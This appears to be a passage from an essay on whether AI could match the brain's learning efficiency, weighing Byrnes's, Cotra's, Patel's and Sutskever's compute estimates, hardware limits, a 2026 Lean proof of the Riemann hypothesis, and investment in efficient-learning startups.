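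Scarce energy may have forced evolution to find an algorithm that learns as much as possible from every spike. Sparse activity may also help learning directly, since memories stored in separate groups of cells interfere less with each other. But scarcity could also have kept evolution away from good algorithms that need more computation than an animal has the energy for. Jamadar describes the brain as organized to minimize energy while maximizing computation, but this does not settle which possibility is right, because it concerns how little energy the brain uses to compute and not how well it uses the results to learn.

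Animals were short of experience as well. They cannot repeat the same experience 960 times, and one mistake with a predator may kill them. Selection should therefore have favoured brains that learn as much as possible from each event, up to the point where the extra food needed for computation outweighed the benefit of fewer mistakes. On this reasoning, the brain's data efficiency is better evidence of a good learning method than its low power use is.

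## From the brain's example to a design engineers could find

Suppose the brain does learn by a much better method than present AI systems use. Premise 4 is that engineers can find this method and run it on the machines they have. Either part could be false even if the earlier premises are true.

### Why nobody has found it yet

AI companies pay researchers very well to make training cheaper, and a method that cut the cost a thousandfold would be worth a fortune. One objection is therefore that if such a method existed, someone would have found it by now. Byrnes associates this objection with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes accepts part of it, agreeing that technologies with great profit potential rarely improve suddenly in ways that were possible many years earlier.

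He lists some exceptions. Wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and arguably nuclear chain reactions all came later than they could have. So did the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, which has more of its wood where the bat meets the ball. He also mentions causal inference, the theory of how to tell causes from correlations, where specialists were confused for decades until Judea Pearl and others developed a simple framework.

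These examples show that simple ideas can go unnoticed, but few people were looking for a better suitcase, and none had an AI company's budget. Pearl's case is closer to AI research, since many able statisticians had worked on the problem, though there was much less money in it.

How much we can learn from a failure to find better methods also depends on what people were looking for. The critic whom Byrnes answered points to Adam, a widely used version of gradient descent. For years, many machine learning theses seemed to propose replacements that beat Adam on some narrow test, yet developers still use it widely more than a decade after it appeared. Researchers have searched thoroughly for a replacement for Adam but not for methods that need less data, because text was easy to get until recently. The objection is therefore weaker against Patel, who thinks a way of learning from little data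 is missing, than against Byrnes, who expects enormous reductions in computation.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel gives a reason to doubt that a leading company has found a better design and kept it secret. He cites an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months. By training on a model's answers, competitors can copy much of what it has learned, but not its architecture or training tricks. He argues that catching up would take longer if those secrets drove most of the progress.

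Another explanation is that the brain's method, like the transformer, would show its full advantage only in large training runs. Forethought cites a projection that better algorithms cut the computation needed by a factor of 21,400 between 2017 and 2025, but would have cut it by a factor of only 155 if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. Forethought also notes that the human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain, yet people can do many calculations that no other primate can.

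Byrnes cannot easily blame a lack of computing power for the failure to find such a method so far. If a single gaming card is enough to train a system of human ability, students and hobbyists have owned the necessary hardware for years. Lower computing requirements increase the number of people who could already have found the method.

He has a different explanation for why nobody has come visibly close. He expects the method to look irrelevant until it is nearly complete, with perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of work between the first impressive result and a system far better than people at almost everything. If he is right, brain simulations would still look unimpressive shortly before success, even after decades of work. But they would also look unimpressive if success were a century away or the method did not exist.

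### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis changes

In 2025, Byrnes's main example of a hard problem was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on the distribution of prime numbers. Whoever proved it would win a million dollars and lasting fame, but nobody had. He argued that this failure did not mean a proof had to be long and intricate, because many proofs look elegant once found.

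On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. He published it as code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof is correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The result supports Byrnes on one point. Very able people failed for 167 years to find a proof that did exist, so their failure was poor evidence that there was none.

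It gives less support to his hope for a simple answer. The code was 17 million lines long. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks that is probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions came to more than 250,000 pages. The argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

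However, the first version was much longer than the proof has to be. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines five days later. That is still long, but it is less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein is also writing a guide for human readers, whose second draft has 265 pages and still assumes thirteen steps without proving them. A learning algorithm might shrink in the same way after someone gets a first, clumsy version to work.

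The proof also gives some support to the objection, because the problem was solved soon after the searchers became more capable. Torres reports that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated attempts. In 2025 Byrnes expected language models to help in the search for a new kind of AI about as much as search engines and programming libraries do, and he did not expect them to find it, but that view is harder to defend now.

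Lean can check every step of a proof, so a model searching for one gets reliable feedback as it works, whereas a new learning algorithm may show its advantage only after an expensive training run. This difference matters least for the kind of method Byrnes has in mind, because if one gaming card can train it, AI systems can test huge numbers of candidates cheaply. If they searched this way for a few years and found nothing, that would be much stronger evidence against him than the failures of human researchers before 2026.

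### Running the brain's methods on a graphics processor

A method that works well in the brain may not save any computation on a chip. The brain's way of learning had to suit cells that are slow, noisy and inactive most of the time, whereas a graphics processor calculates very fast but is often held up by fetching numbers from memory.

Nvidia's H100 chip can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second but can read only about 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its main memory, so it can perform about 590 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. If a network too large for the chip's internal memory processes one moment of experience at a time, the chip performs only two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each one-byte parameter it reads. It then runs at about 0.3 percent (2/590) of its full speed.

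Developers avoid this waste by using each parameter for hundreds of examples at once. A person has a single stream of experience, and each moment changes the brain before the next one. If the brain's efficiency depends on learning one moment at a time, an AI that copied its method would waste most of the chip's capacity. Developers could run hundreds of copies with shared parameters, but then each change to the parameters would combine hundreds of separate experiences, which is closer to how they already train models.

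Scattered activity causes a similar problem because chips fetch numbers in blocks. A program that skips silent units saves little time unless the active ones are stored next to each other. Many learning rules proposed for the brain, such as predictive coding, also need extra computation before each weight update, so the critic doubts that a rule built for nerve cells would beat backpropagation on a graphics processor.

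Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* that research ideas often win because they suit the available machines, whether or not they are the best ideas. The transformer is a good example, because in training it processes all the tokens of a text at once, while an LSTM has to take them in order. Good brain-like designs may have lost to others for this reason, which would help to explain why nobody has noticed them. But this explanation also counts against premise 4, that such designs would run well on existing machines. Companies could build chips to suit such a design, but they are unlikely to pay for one before the design has shown promise, which it may never do on the wrong chip.

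Memory is also a problem for Byrnes's gaming card. Storing one byte for each of a brain's 100 trillion synapses would take 100 terabytes, the main memory of 1,250 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. A large gaming card has 32 gigabytes, enough for 64 billion 4-bit numbers, or one for roughly every 1,600 synapses.

Byrnes has argued that much of the brain's physical detail is unnecessary for what it computes. A complete physical model of a transistor has 22 parameters, for instance, but a computer needs the transistor only to be on or off. This is a good reason to ignore much of the chemistry inside a synapse, but his guess also requires an artificial system to use far fewer numbers than the brain has synapses. An artificial network can save some numbers by using one edge detector across a whole picture, whereas the visual cortex needs a copy for each position. But the critic estimates that the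 early visual cortex has only a few percent of the brain's synapses, so Byrnes's guess would require much larger savings elsewhere.

### The brain as a yardstick for computation

Several people have used the brain to estimate how much less computation AI training could need. The best-known estimate is the "lifetime anchor", from a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It is the amount of computation a brain performs while its owner grows up:

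10¹⁵ operations a second × 10⁹ seconds (about 32 years) = 10²⁴ operations

The number of seconds could be wrong by a factor of two at most, but Carlsmith's range for the number of operations per second allows an error of a factor of 100 either way, so most of the uncertainty in the result comes from that input. The anchor also assumes that engineers can match the brain's learning efficiency, so it is not evidence that they can. Cotra gave it a weight of only 5 percent. She gave 65 percent to far higher estimates, which assume that a brain-sized network would need as much training as present methods suggest.

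Developers have since exceeded the anchor. Grok 4's training used 500 times as many operations, but the model still does not learn new skills as people do. Either the brain performs far more than 10¹⁵ operations a second, or AI models have lacked something other than computation.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejected this way of reasoning in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that a brain and an AI system use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. He pointed out that nobody would expect human-level AI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, the power a brain uses. He also recalled that the roboticist Hans Moravec had used a similar comparison in 1988 to forecast human-level AI for about 2010.

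Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied that such estimates are better for setting bounds than for predicting dates. That seems a fair defence of the lifetime anchor, which suggests that 10²⁴ operations could be enough with the right software but doesn't indicate how long that software will take to write.

In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought allowed for software to improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude once AI systems can do all AI research. Part of that improvement would come from matching the brain, which uses 10²⁴ operations in a human lifetime. The rest would come from going beyond the brain to the best possible learner, since evolution had to work with a small skull, scarce food and a single lifetime of experience. This second part accounts for much of the range, and it is a guess, because nobody has seen a learner that is better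 than the brain in every respect.

Byrnes's estimate is much lower than Cotra's. In *Foom & Doom 1* he expects a future kind of AI to need a thousandth of the computation used to train language models in 2022. Google's PaLM, one of the largest of those models, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, so his estimate is about 2.5 × 10²¹. A gaming card performing 100 trillion useful operations a second would take 290 days to do that many. Spread over a twenty-year childhood, they come to 4 trillion operations a second, less than half of Carlsmith's lowest estimate for the brain. So Byrnes's estimate is right only if the brain does remarkably little computation or the machine can reach adult ability with much less than twenty years' worth of the brain's computation.

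This guess is based on views about the brain that outsiders cannot fully check, and the critic acknowledges that Byrnes may have ideas he considers too dangerous to publish.

The critic thinks training would take at least a thousand times the compute that the best gaming card can offer. This estimate is based mainly on the number of synapses, counted as one parameter each, and the extra compute that known methods need to learn from less data. In using the second input, the critic assumes that future methods will resemble present ones, and admits that this may reflect a lack of imagination.

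The table puts these estimates on one scale. The critic's row assumes that the gaming card runs for the same 290 days.

| Estimate | Operations to train | Share of Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 1/200,000 |
| Lifetime anchor with Carlsmith's lowest figure | 10²² | 1/50,000 |
| Lifetime anchor as Cotra calculated it | 10²⁴ | 1/500 |
| The critic | at least 2.5 × 10²⁴ | at least 1/200 |
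| Lifetime anchor with Carlsmith's highest likely figure | 10²⁶ | 1/5 |

Even the critic's minimum is a small fraction of what one company spent on one model in 2025. The dispute matters mainly because it affects who could train such a system. Byrnes expects tens of thousands of groups worldwide to be able to, so he thinks it would help only marginally if governments knew what every large data centre was running. The critic thinks limits on computing power would still help control training, although a finished system might run on a single card.

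### Opposite forecasts from the same gap

Yarrow Bouchard argues on the Effective Altruism Forum that AI as capable as people is far off because nobody knows how to close the gap in learning efficiency. Byrnes agrees that something fundamental is missing, but he expects its discovery to be sudden and dangerous, probably within 5 to 25 years, though he has little confidence in that range. Their forecasts differ so much because we can't predict from the size of the gap how soon someone will have the missing idea. Similarly, an outsider could have described the state of number theory accurately on 19 November 2026 without guessing what Alpöge would release the next day.

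The critic accepts neither forecast and expects known methods to close most of the gap. The critic adds that AI could replace many workers even if it still learns slowly, because a company can train a model once and run many copies of it.

Patel largely agrees about routine work. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he explains that companies can collect as many examples of any common task as a model needs. Jobs full of unfamiliar problems are harder, and he would bet that employers will want more human software engineers in 2028 than in 2026. For such jobs, he says, AI companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve the efficiency problem. If that works, AI systems that learn inefficiently will have found a more efficient method, and engineers will not need to understand the brain.

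Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, took a position close to Byrnes's in a November 2025 interview with Patel. He said that models generalize much worse than people do, and compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. He expected the second student to have the better career, and thought current models were a more extreme version of the first.

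Sutskever accepted that evolution might have prepared people for seeing and moving, but argued that mathematics and programming are too recent for that. He concluded that people have a better way of learning, and called their example proof that it can be done. One possible obstacle he named is that nerve cells may do more computation than researchers think. The lifetime anchor depends on the same uncertain quantity. He guessed that a system able to learn like a person was 5 to 20 years away, and said he had ideas about the missing principle that he could not discuss freely. Because those ideas are not public, the case he presented rests on the same observations as Patel's.

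### Companies betting on better learning

Investors have put a lot of money into this possibility. Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco company founded in late 2025, wants to train AI with much less data and computation. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*, reports that it raised $180 million in January 2026 and another $1 billion in October, at four times its January valuation. It had no product on sale at the time. Flourish, which is developing brain-inspired AI that uses less energy, was seeking about $500 million in May. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised about $1 billion in March.

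These sums reflect what investors hope for. Even a small chance of a thousandfold saving could justify them, so they are not evidence that anyone has found one. Q Labs offers more evidence, because its Slowrun contest publishes results that others can check, but the best multiplier reported on the contest's scale is still about 13, reached by q0.

Flapping Airplanes can also succeed without learning anything from the brain. Its co-founder Asher Spector says it is betting that demand for AI will grow faster than the supply of chips and data. The company has been writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's chips. Stanciuc quotes Spector as saying that even 10 percent more performance from each chip would be extremely valuable.
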